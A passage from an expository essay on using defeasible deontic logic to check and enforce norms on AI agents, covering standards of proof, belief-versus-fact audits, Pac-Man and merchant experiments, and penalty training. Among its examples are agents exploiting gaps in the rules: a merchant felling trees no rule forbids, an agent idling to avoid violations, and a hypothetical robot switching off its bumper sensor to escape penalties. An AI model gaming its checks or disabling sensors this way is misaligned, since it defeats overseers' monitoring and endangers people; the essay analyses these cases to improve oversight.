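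An author can also vary the burden with the circumstances. In *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation*, Prakken and Sartor distinguish default burdens from inverted ones, such as that of a doctor who has harmed a patient and must prove that she took due care. Another of their systems allows defeasible reasoning about who bears the burden of persuasion. A robot could then have the benefit of the doubt in general but lose it if its operator had switched off the camera.

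Strength of evidence is harder to represent, because defeasible deontic logic has no numbers. If three cameras indicate that a robot touched a visitor and one bumper sensor indicates that it did not, the result is a tie unless the author has ranked the sensors. The logic does have grades of proof, however, and two of them differ in how they handle ambiguity. A statement is ambiguous if there is a case for it and a case against it and no priority decides between them. Suppose that a robot passes a visitor in a narrow corridor, that its camera indicates contact and its bumper indicates none, and that the theory contains these rules:

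- the camera rule: camera ⇒C contact
- the bumper rule: bumper ⇒C ¬contact
- the contact rule: contact ⇒C ¬benevolent
- the presumption: ⇒C benevolent

The contact rule has priority over the presumption, but neither sensor has priority over the other, so "contact" is ambiguous.

Under *ambiguity blocking*, the contact rule does not apply, because the program cannot prove contact. Nothing then opposes the presumption, so the program concludes that the robot was benevolent. The proof conditions in Neufeld's papers use ambiguity blocking.

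Under *ambiguity propagation*, the doubt about contact carries over to benevolence. A rule with unproved conditions can still oppose a conclusion if those conditions have *support*. Roughly, a statement has support if it follows from a rule whose conditions have support and no stronger rule defeats that argument. Contact has support from the camera, so the contact rule still opposes the presumption, and the program cannot prove that the robot was benevolent. It cannot prove the opposite either, because that would require a proof of contact.

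Under the missing-proof test, the robot complies if the logic blocks ambiguity and commits a violation if the logic propagates it. Under the proved-breach test, the robot passes either way.

Grigoris Antoniou, David Billington, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher described both variants in a paper of 2000. In 2010 they proved that the notions of provability in defeasible logic form a chain, in which whatever meets a stricter standard also meets the looser ones. A compliance checker could use such a chain as a scale of standards of proof. Applied to the claim that the robot touched the visitor, it looks like this:

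| Evidence about contact | Strictest standard met |
|---|---|
| The program enters the contact as a fact | definite proof |
| The camera indicates contact and nothing opposes it | defeasible proof with propagation |
| The camera indicates contact, a bumper in working order would be evidence against it, and two maintenance logs disagree about whether the bumper worked | defeasible proof with blocking |
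| The camera and a bumper known to work disagree, with no ranking | support only |

Contrary evidence should meet a stricter standard where a wrong finding of harm would be worse. Support might be enough to make a robot slow down, while a report that holds its operator responsible could require defeasible proof with propagation. The cautious model in Pac-Man uses a lower standard than any of these, since it requires only that the ghost could step into Pac-Man's cell, not evidence that it will.

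### What the agent believed and what was true

A stricter standard of proof does not help if the decisive evidence never reached the checker. The verdict can then be right given what the agent believed but wrong given the facts. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) formalizes this difference. It adds belief ("doxastic") operators to a simple deontic logic, so that a norm can depend on what an agent believes or considers possible. The resulting logic is not defeasible deontic logic.

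In Engesser and Ciabattoni's main example, an emergency vehicle approaches an autonomous car from behind. The car ought to move right to let it pass, and violating this norm has a weight of 1. But the car must not move right if a cyclist is there, and violating that norm has a weight of 2. The car believes that the emergency vehicle is coming and has no belief either way about a cyclist. For each decision, they calculate the total weight of violations once from the facts and once from the car's beliefs. For the beliefs, they use the worst case the car cannot rule out. They consider the best case unrealistic and reject an average because the possible situations need not be equally likely.

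| Perspective | Car stays in lane | Car moves right |
|---|---|---|
| Car's beliefs | 1 | 2 |
| Facts, if there is no cyclist | 1 | 0 |
| Facts, if there is a cyclist | 1 | 2 |

Given its beliefs, the car should stay in its lane. If there is no cyclist, staying violates a duty that the car could have fulfilled without breaking any other norm. If "cyclist" were on a closed-world list, the program would enter ¬cyclist because nobody had detected one, and the car would move over whether or not the lane was clear.

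Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives coincide if the decision problem meets certain conditions. At least one decision must be available, and every available decision must be consistent with the facts, norms and beliefs in the description. The problem must also be *local*, meaning that the condition of every norm refers only to the agent's own beliefs, and that the agent either controls or has a definite belief about whether the norm exists and whether its content holds. The problem must also be *truthful*, meaning that the agent has no false beliefs about matters outside its control, although it may lack beliefs about some of them. Each decision's total weight of violations is then the same from both perspectives, so the best decisions are also the same.

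They rewrite the norms to make the example local. The car must move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist, and it must not move right if it cannot rule one out. Each norm now has a weight of 1. For a car that is unsure about the cyclist, the penalty is 0 for staying in its lane and 1 for moving right from either perspective, even though the lane to its right is in fact empty.

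The perspectives agree because the duty has changed, although the car has no more information about the cyclist than before. The original norm required the car to let the emergency vehicle pass, and the rewritten one excuses the car whenever it is uncertain.

The drawback of this change is clearer when the car has a false belief. Suppose it is sure there is no cyclist, moves right and hits one. The problem is not truthful, so the theorem does not apply. If we apply the definitions by hand, though, the rewritten norms give a cost of 0 from both perspectives, because their conditions mention only the car's beliefs and not whether a cyclist is actually there.

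When a norm concerns something that an agent does not control, and the agent has a false belief about it, checking compliance against the agent's beliefs can give a different result from checking it against the facts. If a door ought to be locked and a guard robot wrongly believes that somebody has locked it, the norm has been violated, but a check of the robot's beliefs finds no violation.

Writing norms about beliefs can make a problem local but not truthful, because truthfulness depends on the agent's sensors and on the world. Such norms help the agent decide what to do, because it can always tell whether they apply. An auditor who wants to know whether anyone was hurt also needs the original norm about actual cyclists. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented their method, and they leave constitutive norms to future work, so the method does not yet cover the norms of benevolence.

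### Evidence that arrives after the act

Suppose that a delivery robot crosses a hospital corridor at 14:02 under these rules:

- the duty: ⇒O benevolent
- the presumption: ⇒C benevolent
- the foot rule: overFoot →C ¬benevolent

One of the robot's wheels rolls over a visitor's foot, but no sensor registers this, so the only fact in the theory is that the robot crossed the corridor. The program derives +∂O benevolent from the duty and +∂C benevolent from the presumption, so it finds no violation.

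The next day the visitor brings a video that clearly shows the wheel on the foot. An auditor adds the fact "overFoot" to the theory of 14:02 and reruns the prover. It returns +∆C ¬benevolent and −∂C benevolent, so the robot violated its duty under both the proved-breach test and the missing-proof test.

Each derivation is correct given the facts available when it was made. The act was still a breach from the start, because the wheel was on the foot at 14:02. The forbidden-action test can use such evidence only if it concerns the situation before the act, for example by showing that a foot was in the robot's path.

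The closed-world definition makes the audit more complicated. If "overFoot" is on the list of properties, the theory of 14:02 already contains the fact ¬overFoot. Adding the fact overFoot would make both definitely provable, so the auditor has to delete the old fact first. If the absence of an injury is only a presumption, ⇒C ¬overFoot, the auditor can add the new evidence and leave everything else in place. Weaker evidence, such as a blurred video, could also defeat a presumption if it entered as a defeasible rule with priority, but it could never defeat a fact.

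Late evidence may also create new duties. The facts in Pac-Man's theory normally last for one step, but Neufeld and colleagues added persistent facts, such as Pac-Man having eaten a blue ghost, so that later permissions could depend on them. The hospital could record the injury as a persistent fact, and a duty to apologise to the visitor would then take effect when the video arrived.

The supervisor already keeps records of some of this. In the 2021 version, Neufeld and colleagues save each violation report as a timestamped file with the state of the game, and the 2022 reports also list the actions that were available. But the supervisor writes these reports only when it finds no compliant action. It would write none for the hospital corridor or for the collision at the power pellet, because both moves passed. It can also log all of the prover's conclusions, which is closer to what an auditor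 needs. To show both that the verdict was correctly derived and that the act was a breach, the record must hold the following for every action, including those that passed:

- the time, the action and the alternatives
- the facts entered, and for each negative one, whether a sensor had indicated an absence or had merely reported nothing
- the rules and priorities in force, the version of the prover, and the test for violations
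- the prover's conclusions and the verdict
- the observed outcome and any later evidence, with the date on which each item arrived

An auditor can use the first four items to repeat the original derivation and the last to rerun it with the new facts. The rules must be the ones in force at the time, because checking the act against a norm the hospital adopted later would establish only that it would be a breach today. Storing all this need not be a burden in a small system. For example, the theory for Pac-Man's ban on eating ghosts rarely had more than 50 rules, and the prover processed it in about a millisecond.

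The record should also show which information the designers had connected to the checker. In the collision case, the game program held the positions of the pellets, and the designers could have passed them to the checker but had not. In the corridor, no device had registered the foot. Anyone who assigns responsibility for the breach needs to know which of these happened. For the same reason, the auditor should enter the video as a separate item and leave the original facts unchanged. If someone corrected those facts in place, it would look as though the program had data on the foot at 14:02 and passed the robot anyway.

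## Harms the rules do not mention

In the hospital corridor, the rules already classified rolling over a foot as not benevolent, and only the fact was missing. But a checker can also have every fact and still pass a harmful act if no rule connects those facts with harm. The default then supplies a proof that the act was benevolent. This happens in the forest game of Neufeld and colleagues, where the merchant has a duty to be environmentally friendly.

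### The merchant and the trees

Gathering wood takes two actions. *Extract* turns a tree into wood on the ground, and *pick up* moves that wood into the merchant's inventory. Rocks yield ore in the same way. The merchant earns a reward for each extraction, each pickup, and delivering the goods to the market. The original rules require the merchant to be environmentally friendly (⇒O env) and presume that it is (⇒C env). Deforestation counts as not environmentally friendly. Picking up wood counts as deforestation under the pickup rule (woodHere, pickup →C deforest), but a merchant who carries no wood may pick some up.

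Neufeld and colleagues therefore expected a merchant that earned as much reward as it could while obeying the norms to reach the market with exactly one piece of wood. The best path under these rules does end that way, but the merchant also fells more trees along the way and leaves the wood on the ground, because felling alone earns a small reward.

Suppose that the merchant already carries wood and fells another tree. The facts are treeHere, hasWood and extract, and the proof is short:

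1. +∂O env, from the duty.
2. −∂C deforest. The pickup rule is the only rule for deforestation, and the merchant has picked nothing up.
3. +∂C env. The presumption applies, and the only rule against it does not.

Felling the tree passes all three tests for violations. Better sensors would not change this, because the checker's data already include the tree, the felling and the wood in the inventory. Removing the default would not single out the felling either, because walking past a tree would then also fail the missing-proof test, and the results of the other two tests would stay the same.

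Neufeld and colleagues then add a felling rule, under which extracting at a tree also counts as deforestation (treeHere, extract →C deforest). They also have to widen the exception so that a merchant who may pick up wood may also fell a tree. Otherwise, the merchant could take one piece of wood from the forest floor but could not fell a tree to get it. Under the extended rules, the merchant in their example takes wood from one tree and leaves the others standing.

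The extended rules have gaps too. None of them concerns rocks, so the merchant can mine all the ore on its way and the program will still prove each time that the merchant is environmentally friendly. The exception also permits some of the felling that the new rule was meant to stop. Permission to fell depends on what the merchant carries, and a merchant that leaves the wood on the ground still carries none, so it may fell tree after tree and pick up wood only from the last. It then arrives with exactly one piece of wood, as a compliant merchant should. The norms would have allowed this, although the merchant in Neufeld's experiment picked up the first wood it came across and ignored the other trees. One way to close this gap is to record the first felling as a persistent fact and make the permission depend on that.

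### What the permission hides

In the extended rules, the permission to fell has to follow from the permission to pick up. An ordinary strong permission is a defeater and cannot trigger another rule. Neufeld and colleagues therefore use a third subscript, P, for rules that conclude that something is permitted:

- ¬hasWood ⇒P pickup
- P(pickup) ⇒P extract

Nothing in the 2022 paper stops a permitted pickup from counting as deforestation, so even the first pickup is a breach under the proof conditions. Yet the paper's final formula allows it, which is inconsistent with the printed rules.

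The missing piece is the dissertation's defeater, P(pickup) ⇝C ¬pickup. The dissertation's later experiments contain another mismatch. There, the permission to pick up also requires wood to be lying in the merchant's cell. Read literally, this condition would give the merchant no permission to pick up at a standing tree, where no wood is lying yet, and hence no permission to fell it. In the experiment the merchant fells its first tree anyway, so the program presumably used a different condition.

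The dissertation's defeater also has a cost. Because it blocks the conclusion that a pickup took place, no other rule about pickups can apply. Suppose the author later learns that birds nest in the dead wood and adds this rule:

nestHere, pickup →C ¬env

A merchant with an empty inventory picks up wood with a nest in it. The permission applies, so the program cannot prove the pickup, and the nest rule has no effect. The presumption still holds, so the program proves that the merchant is environmentally friendly, even though this time a rule mentions the harm.

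An author can avoid this by making the pickup rule defeasible and aiming the defeater at its conclusion:

- woodHere, pickup ⇒C deforest
- P(pickup) ⇝C ¬deforest

The first pickup then remains a recorded fact but does not count as deforestation. The nest rule still applies to it and gives a definite proof of "¬env".

### Why temporal logic has no operator for duty

Neufeld and colleagues used the merchant to test whether existing safety tools could enforce norms. Many of these tools use *linear temporal logic*, which describes paths, which are endless sequences of states. If p is a statement about a state, G(p) means that p is true in every state of the path, F(p) that it is true in at least one, and X(p) that it is true in the next. An engineer writes a formula such as G(¬collision), and the tool trains or restricts an agent to make the formula as likely as possible to hold.

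Linear temporal logic extends classical logic, so it has no defeasible rules, defeaters or defaults. It also has no operator for obligation. Guido Governatori conjectured in 2015 that it cannot represent norms at all. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan replied in 2018 with formulas that describe the compliant paths in Governatori's example. According to Neufeld, the two sides meant different things by representing a norm.

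Neufeld and colleagues prove Governatori's conjecture for one of these meanings. Suppose a temporal formula D(p, q) represents the norm "p is obligatory when q", so that it is true of exactly those paths that comply with the norm, and its negation represents "p is not obligatory when q" in the same way. Suppose also that an agent can fulfil at least one obligation, and take a path on which it does.

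1. The path complies with the obligation, so D(p, q) is true of it.
2. The negated norm is a permission to leave p undone. Nobody can violate a permission, so the path complies with the negated norm too.
3. Therefore ¬D(p, q) is also true of the path, which is a contradiction.

The proof works because compliance differs from truth. "Helmets are obligatory" and "helmets are not obligatory" cannot both be true, but a cyclist who wears a helmet complies with both. Neufeld and colleagues choose to keep the operator by dropping the requirement that the negated formula match compliance with the negated norm. The formula then describes compliant behaviour but does not represent the norm itself.

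In the other, more modest sense, representing a norm means writing a *compliance specification*, a formula that is true of exactly those paths on which no violation occurs. For a single obligation O(p|q), the formula is G(q → p), which means that p holds in every state where q holds. Exceptions have to go into the condition, so if p is obligatory except when r holds, the formula becomes G(¬r → p). Writing such a formula by hand is laborious and error-prone for a system with many norms, exceptions and layers of constitutive rules, so Neufeld and colleagues wrote an algorithm to do it.

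### Testing every set of labels

The algorithm applies the missing-proof test to every possible set of labels, which are the observable properties a state can have. For each set, it adds the labels outside the set to the theory as negations. If the test finds a violation, the algorithm marks the set as bad. The final formula forbids the agent from ever being in a state with a bad set of labels.

Neufeld's example is a duty to save electricity when a room is empty (empty ⇒O save), where having the lights off counts as saving it (¬on →C save). The two labels, "empty" and "on", give four sets. If the room is occupied, there is no duty. If it is empty and dark, the prover derives both the duty and its fulfilment. Only the set with both labels is bad, because the duty applies and the prover cannot derive that electricity is being saved. The result is G(¬(on ∧ empty)), which means the lights must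 never be on in an empty room.

This example needs no default because its norms specify what counts as saving electricity, whereas the merchant's norms specify only what counts as failing to be environmentally friendly. Without the default ⇒C env, every set is bad, just as every move by Pac-Man was a violation, so the formula forbids the merchant to be in any state. No path can satisfy it, even one where the merchant stands still.

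The original rules mention two labels, woodHere and hasWood. With the dissertation's defeater in place, the verdicts are as follows:

| Merchant's situation | Any action, without ⇒C env | Pickup, with ⇒C env | Other actions, with ⇒C env |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wood here, carries none | violation | no violation | no violation |
| No wood here, carries some | violation | no violation | no violation |
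| Wood here, carries none | violation | no violation | no violation |
| Wood here, carries some | violation | violation | no violation |

"Other actions" include felling a tree. The translation has the same gaps as the rules, because it queries the prover about each situation and the prover has only those rules.

Ten labels give 1,024 sets, and the 29 labels in this version of the game give about 537 million. At a millisecond per prover run, roughly the time a run took in Pac-Man, checking them all would take more than six days. Neufeld points out that the algorithm can skip labels that the norms do not mention, which leaves four sets for the original rules and eight for the extended ones. This is sound because a label that appears in no rule cannot change a verdict. For the same reason, a harm that depends only on such labels cannot affect the formula.

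### Actions and later exceptions

The formula can refer only to states, while the merchant's norms concern actions. A second algorithm therefore replaces each action with a change of state. Picking up wood becomes "wood is here now, and in the next state the merchant has collected it". For the original rules, the result is

G((woodHere ∧ hasWood) → ¬(woodHere ∧ X(collected))).

Whenever the merchant is in a cell with wood and already carries some, it must not collect more. This rule works because the merchant can come to carry more wood only by picking it up. Felling is harder to distinguish from other actions. Neufeld and colleagues describe it as "a tree is here now, and wood is here in the next state", which also fits a merchant who walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood already lies. If that merchant carries wood, the formula forbids the walk, although nobody fells anything.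 Some actions have no suitable description. A driver may have a duty to sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the wrong lane, but the car may swerve back without the horn, or carry on despite it.

The tool for enforcing these formulas was still under development, so instead of running an agent, Neufeld and colleagues chose by hand the best paths that satisfied the formulas. These matched the paths the merchant took under the normative supervisor. This is reasonable evidence that the translation suits this map, but the map does not contain the troublesome case of wood that already lies next to a tree.

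New norms are harder to accommodate after the translation. Suppose the owner of the forest begins to sell licences that permit a merchant to pick up more wood. In defeasible deontic logic, adding the rule licence ⇒P pickup is enough, given the existing defeater. In temporal logic, the existing formula forbids the pickup with or without a licence. Adding another formula cannot change this, because it can only exclude more paths. Someone has to run the algorithm again with the new label and then reconfigure the tool that restrains the agent.

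The published recipe would get the licence wrong even then. It describes a bad set by listing only the labels that are present. For a merchant without a licence this gives "wood is here and the merchant carries wood", which is also true of a merchant with one, so the licensed pickup stays forbidden. The description must list the absent labels too:

G((woodHere ∧ hasWood ∧ ¬licence) → ¬(woodHere ∧ X(collected))).

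The mistake does not show up with the merchant's original norms, because their exception depends on a label being absent. Neufeld and colleagues state a theorem that the formula for states describes exactly the compliant paths. That formula has the same omission, and the theorem holds only with this correction.

The formulas also omit the reasons for the norms, which Neufeld considers a drawback. They contain neither "env" nor "deforest". A forester who reads the constitutive rules can see that they protect the environment by preventing deforestation, and may then ask why they don't mention felling. A forester who reads the temporal formula has no reason to ask this. The formula also can't treat one breach as less serious than another, which matters for the pacifist merchant, who sometimes cannot avoid a forbidden area.

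### Finding the missing rules

Once somebody has noticed a harm, adding a constitutive norm is an easy fix. The felling rule fits on one line, and the prover uses it from the next move on. But the norm does not help anyone notice the harm. In the merchant's case, a person had to see the felled trees in the drawing of its path and recognise them as a problem.

A rule author who distrusts a whole class of acts can reverse the presumption for that class. This applies prohibitive closure to facts instead of permissions. If the rule extract ⇒C ¬env takes priority over the default, every extraction counts as harmful until a stronger rule exempts it. This would have flagged both the felling and the mining before anyone had named either. It would also have flagged harmless extractions, so it does not show which acts do harm, but it forces a person to classify each kind of extraction before the merchant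 can go ahead.

Violation reports do not help here, because felling is not a violation under the original rules. The inference log of the theorem prover, SPINdle, is more useful because it classifies each rule as applied, defeated or discarded, where "discarded" means that the rule's conditions did not hold. If the log shows that the program applied the presumption and discarded every rule against it, the checker could report "nothing known against this act" instead of "environmentally friendly".

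A program could then group these acts by action and surroundings. For the merchant's forest, the list would be short, with entries such as "walks north", "extracts at a tree" and "extracts at a rock". Someone who knows forests would probably question the last two. Such a review can reveal a harm that nobody has named if the reviewer recognises it and the labels distinguish it. If trees and rocks shared a label, felling and mining would form a single entry. If the merchant trampled a rare plant that had no label, the list would show only that the merchant had walked north. Measuring the state of the forest would catch more than checking the merchant's inventory does. For example, counting the standing trees would have revealed the felling even if no one had read the list.

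Language models can also extend the rules by translating a legal text, such as a forestry code, into defeasible rules. This helps when the law covers a harm that the rule writer overlooked. If the code treats felling as damage, a correct translation contains the felling rule from the start. But even a perfect translation leaves out any harm that the legislators did not think of.

The default also makes some translation errors much harder to notice than others. If the model invents a prohibition, the merchant refuses to do something harmless, and somebody is likely to complain. If it drops the clause on felling, the program proves that felling is environmentally friendly and reports nothing. A single accuracy figure for the whole translation would hide this difference. A better test would be to construct one breaching act for each clause of the code and count how many of these acts the translated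 rules allow. A language model can also suggest harms missing from the code. Some may be new to the author, who still has to decide which are real and whether the labels can express them.

### Learning from what experts avoid

A system can also look for missing norms in people's behaviour. Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, describe one that learns norms as readable logical rules. It starts with recordings of experts and a learning agent that knows its goal but no norms, and then repeats these steps:

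1. The agent learns which actions best serve its goal.
2. The system picks out an action that the agent prefers in some state but that does not occur in the recordings.
3. A program called ACUITY generalises from this example to a rule about which actions are invalid.
4. The system subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever the agent breaks the rule, and the agent learns again.

ACUITY uses *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that fit given examples. At this stage, a person can reject a proposed rule, point to concepts that a better one might use, or supply another example.

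Deane and Ray tried this in a traffic simulation. From recordings of experts, the system learned that a move is invalid if it takes the car off the road or into a junction at a red light. They then added recordings from a larger map, where the experts briefly left the road to avoid a pothole, and the system learned a rule against driving into the pothole. Strict prohibitions on both would have left the car unable to get past, but newer rules carry larger penalties, so the car accepts the smaller penalty for leaving the road and drives around the pothole.

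Unlike the merchant's permission, this exception does not remove the violation, since the car is still penalized for leaving the road. The ranking also depends on the order in which the system learns the rules. If it had learned about potholes first and about staying on the road later, leaving the road would presumably have carried the larger penalty, and the car would have driven through the pothole. Having a person rank the norms by importance avoids this problem. The evidence for the system is still limited. Deane and Ray show the rules it learned and how it handles the pothole case, but they give no error rates and do not say how many recordings it needs.

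Of these repairs, it is the only one that can find an unnamed harm before anyone has recognised it as a harm. Suppose that expert merchants take wood from a single tree and walk past the rest. An agent rewarded for felling would fell a second tree, and the system would detect that no expert ever does. If its vocabulary includes trees and the contents of the inventory, it could infer a rule against felling while carrying wood. It would not identify the rule's purpose, which is to protect the forest, so someone would have to connect the rule to deforestation for that reason to appear in a verdict.

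The method fails for harms that the experts also cause. If they all mine ore, mining appears in the recordings and the method never treats it as suspect. The method can also flag harmless actions, since an action may be missing from the recordings only because no expert was ever in that situation. The agent would then learn to avoid the action unless a person rejected the rule. Neufeld raises two further objections to learning norms from demonstrations. Nobody has proposed a way to verify that the demonstrations show ethical behaviour, and there is evidence that people apply different norms to machines than to one another. It might therefore be acceptable for an expert merchant to fell a tree but not for a machine to do so.

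## What happens when a learning agent is trained and restrained by these verdicts

A checker's verdicts can also shape what an agent does next. In Neufeld's systems, they rule out some of the agent's moves, act as penalties it learns from, or both. Mistaken verdicts then lead to mistaken behaviour, as when the merchant cut down trees because no rule classified felling as harmful.

### Filtering moves before the agent acts

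The normative supervisor sits between the part of the agent that identifies the current state and the policy that picks an action. Neufeld and colleagues describe a cycle that repeats before every move:

1. The agent passes its current state and a list of available actions to the supervisor.
2. One translator turns the state into facts, such as the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts.
3. Another translator turns the norms into rules. It generates only the constitutive rules that matter in the current state, which is faster than giving the theorem prover the rules for every cell of the maze.
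4. The theorem prover, SPINdle, returns its conclusions.
5. The supervisor removes every action that the conclusions forbid. If one action is obligatory, it keeps only that one.
6. The policy picks the remaining action with the highest estimated reward.

Sometimes no action remains after the fifth step, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil by scoring each action. It adds a temporary obligation to perform the action, reruns the prover, and subtracts the number of defeated rules from the number of applied ones. It passes the highest-scoring actions to the policy. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts among the commands of the Vedas. His principle was to prefer the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

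The filter works on an already trained agent, so a change in the norms takes effect at the next move. Neufeld and colleagues tested it in a maze of 20 by 11 cells with two ghosts. Over 1,000 games, an agent without the supervisor ate 1.74 ghosts per game, won 90.9% of its games and scored 1,608 points on average. With the supervisor enforcing the vegan rule, the same kind of agent ate 0.043 ghosts per game, won 90.7% and scored 1,210. Most of the lost points are the value of the ghosts it no longer ate.

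The drawback is that the agent cannot plan around norms it does not know. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose route leads through a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn back, whereas a car that knew of the prohibition would have taken another route from the start. In Neufeld's later version, the road leading to the private one is one-way. By the time the supervisor intervenes, a violation is unavoidable because the car can only trespass or reverse illegally.

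### Penalties during training

Neufeld's remedy was to use the verdicts in training as well. The supervisor checks each move the learning agent makes, and instead of blocking forbidden moves it attaches a penalty to them. For a state s and an action a, the penalty function is

R(s, a) = p if Th(s) yields +∂O ¬a, and 0 otherwise,

where p is a fixed negative number. This is the forbidden-action test with a price attached. The agent learns two sets of estimates, one for the rewards of the game and one for the penalties.

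A policy is *maximally compliant* if no other policy has a better expected total of penalties from any state. It may still include violations if some are unavoidable. Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty p does not affect which policies are maximally compliant. Let N be the expected number of forbidden moves under a policy, with later moves counting somewhat less. The policy's expected total is then p × N. If one policy has N = 0.2 and another has N = 0.5, their totals are −0.2 and −0.5 when p is −1, and −20 and −50 when p is −100. The first policy is better for any negative p, so Neufeld sets p to −1.

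Neufeld tried two ways for the agent to choose an action using both sets of estimates. Under strict priority, the agent considers only the actions with the best penalty estimate and uses the game's rewards to choose among them. Under a weighted sum, it multiplies the penalty estimate by a weight w and adds the result to the reward estimate.

In the weighted sum, the size of the penalty matters again. With p = −1 and w = 100, the penalty for a breach is 100 points, so the agent still gains by eating a ghost worth 200. Tripling either number raises the penalty to 300 points, which is more than the ghost is worth. The theorem therefore establishes which policies are the most compliant, but a weighted learner will find one of them only if the weight is large enough. Neufeld relies on a 2021 result by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that a suitable weight exists under certain conditions.

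### Benevolent Pac-Man

In 2022, Neufeld tested all this on Pac-Man and the norms of benevolence, in the small maze of five cells by three. The ghost and the power pellet start in opposite corners, and there are eleven food pellets. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 test games. Strict priority and the weighted sum led to the same policy, so they share a row:

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
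|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Penalty training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Plain learner with filtering | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0.0 |
| Penalty training with filtering | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Penalty training prevented about five-sixths of the ghost-eating. The theorem about maximal compliance does not guarantee more, because it applies to the best policy, which an agent may not have reached after 9,000 games. With the filter also on, the trained agent ate one ghost in 1,000 games. A compliant move must therefore nearly always have been available, so most of the 142 ghosts eaten without the filter were avoidable. The agent ate that one ghost in the type of collision at the power pellet that the supervisor could not foresee.

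The plain learner with filtering never ate a ghost, but it won fewer than half its games. Its estimates came from a game where eating ghosts was allowed, and the filter kept overriding them. The filter had hardly affected the win rate in the larger maze. The difference may be because a fifteen-cell grid leaves far less room to go around a ghost.

Combining both methods gives the highest average score in the table, but only by about seven points over the plain learner. Losing a game instead of winning it lowers the score by 1,000 points, so a different result in seven games out of 1,000 could account for that gap. The difference in ghosts eaten is far too large to be due to chance in the test games. But Neufeld does not report repeated training runs, so the figures do not show how much the outcome varies from one trained agent to the next.

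Neufeld then added the explicit permission to eat the blue ghost and trained the agents again. They won 68.5% of their games, scored 441.71 and ate 0.851 ghosts per game, exactly like the plain learner. This is expected because no move is forbidden with the permission in force, so every penalty is zero and the agents learn only from the game's rewards.

### What the experiment can show about the presumption

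None of these agents had the rule ⇒C benevolent among its norms, and adding it would not have changed any penalty under the forbidden-action test. The results therefore don't test the presumption of benevolence, but they are good evidence that an agent can learn from an abstract duty through a chain of norms.

An experiment could test the presumption by basing the agent's penalties on the missing-proof test. Neufeld's papers do not report one, but the definitions suggest what would happen. Without the default, every move counts as a violation and loses one point, so the total penalty depends only on how long the game lasts. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the total penalty is 4.1 points for a game of 5 steps and 8.8 for a game of 20. An agent that put compliance first would learn to end the game as quickly as possible. Being eaten by the ghost may take less time than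 eating eleven pellets, so Pac-Man could get the lowest penalty by letting the ghost eat him early. In a game without an end, all policies would have the same penalty, and the agent would go back to eating ghosts for points.

With the default presumption of benevolence, only moves that count as eating the ghost are penalized, so the agent can learn from the difference between penalized and unpenalized moves. Whether penalty training works at all could therefore depend on this presumption, if the penalties come from a test that checks for proof of benevolence.

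The choice of test also affects how an agent learns to treat evidence. Suppose that a robot can switch off its bumper sensor, that this saves time, and that a collision enters the theory only if the sensor registers it. Under the proved-breach test, a collision with the sensor off is not penalized, so a robot in training would have a reason to switch the sensor off. The missing-proof test removes that reason if the rules contain the defeater from the earlier example (sensorOff ⇝C ¬benevolent), because switching off the sensor then brings the same penalty as a collision. Without the defeater, the robot would still be presumed benevolent, so it would have a reason to switch the sensor off under this test too.

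### Norms that the learner cannot perceive

The agents in the small maze stored an estimate for every action in every state. This becomes impractical in larger games, so Neufeld also trained agents that calculate their estimates from a few features of the situation, such as the number of ghosts within one step. These agents played in the larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, both off-limits:

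| Agent | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain learner | 90.8% | 1545.91 | 0.823 / 0.846 |
| Penalty training | 91.9% | 1228.40 | 0.019 / 0.015 |
| Plain learner with filtering | 91.1% | 1216.41 | 0.002 / 0.041 |
| Penalty training with filtering | 90.4% | 1204.47 | 0.0 / 0.021 |

Neufeld concludes that penalty training works better than filtering here, presumably because the trained agent learns to avoid places where it could be trapped. But the totals in 1,000 games are 34 ghosts with penalty training and 43 with filtering, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger that combining the two methods, with 21 ghosts, works better than filtering alone.

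The table shows only the weighted sum for penalty training because strict priority failed in this maze. The agent trained with strict priority stayed in its starting position, where it could not violate a norm, instead of playing the game.

The trained agent also failed when it was permitted to eat the blue ghost. It still avoided both ghosts, eating 0.018 blue and 0.017 orange per game, although eating the blue one no longer carried a penalty. Its features recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour, so it could not learn to treat them differently. The plain learner with filtering ate 0.831 blue ghosts and no orange ones per game, because the supervisor receives each ghost's position separately. After Neufeld gave the trained agent one feature for each colour, it ate 0.813 blue and 0.020 orange ghosts per game.

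An exception in the norms changes a trained agent's behaviour only if the agent's features distinguish the exceptional cases. If they don't, the exception has no effect on what the agent learns, even if a theorem prover applies it correctly every time.

### The pacifist merchant

Benevolent Pac-Man has one duty, and each move either complies with it or breaches it. The pacifist merchant, a second version of the merchant game, shows what happens when a breach is unavoidable and some breaches are worse than others. As in the earlier example, the merchant must negotiate when bandits attack, which it can do by unloading its goods. It must also stay out of dangerous areas, where the bandits attack. The duty to negotiate is therefore a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when the merchant has already violated the ban on entering dangerous areas.

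On the map, the only way to the market leads through one dangerous area, and a second one lies on a profitable detour. A merchant that takes the norms seriously should enter the first area, give up its goods, and stay out of the second.

Defining compliance so that this behaviour comes out best is surprisingly hard. Neufeld and colleagues consider two definitions. An agent is *fully compliant* if it violates no obligation. It is *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation it violates, it fulfils a contrary-to-duty obligation that the violation brings into force. Both definitions have trouble with a well-known pair of norms, "do not kill" and "if you kill, kill gently". A fully compliant agent never kills, so the second norm never applies and is redundant. Under weak compliance the first norm is redundant instead, because an agent that always kills gently still complies.

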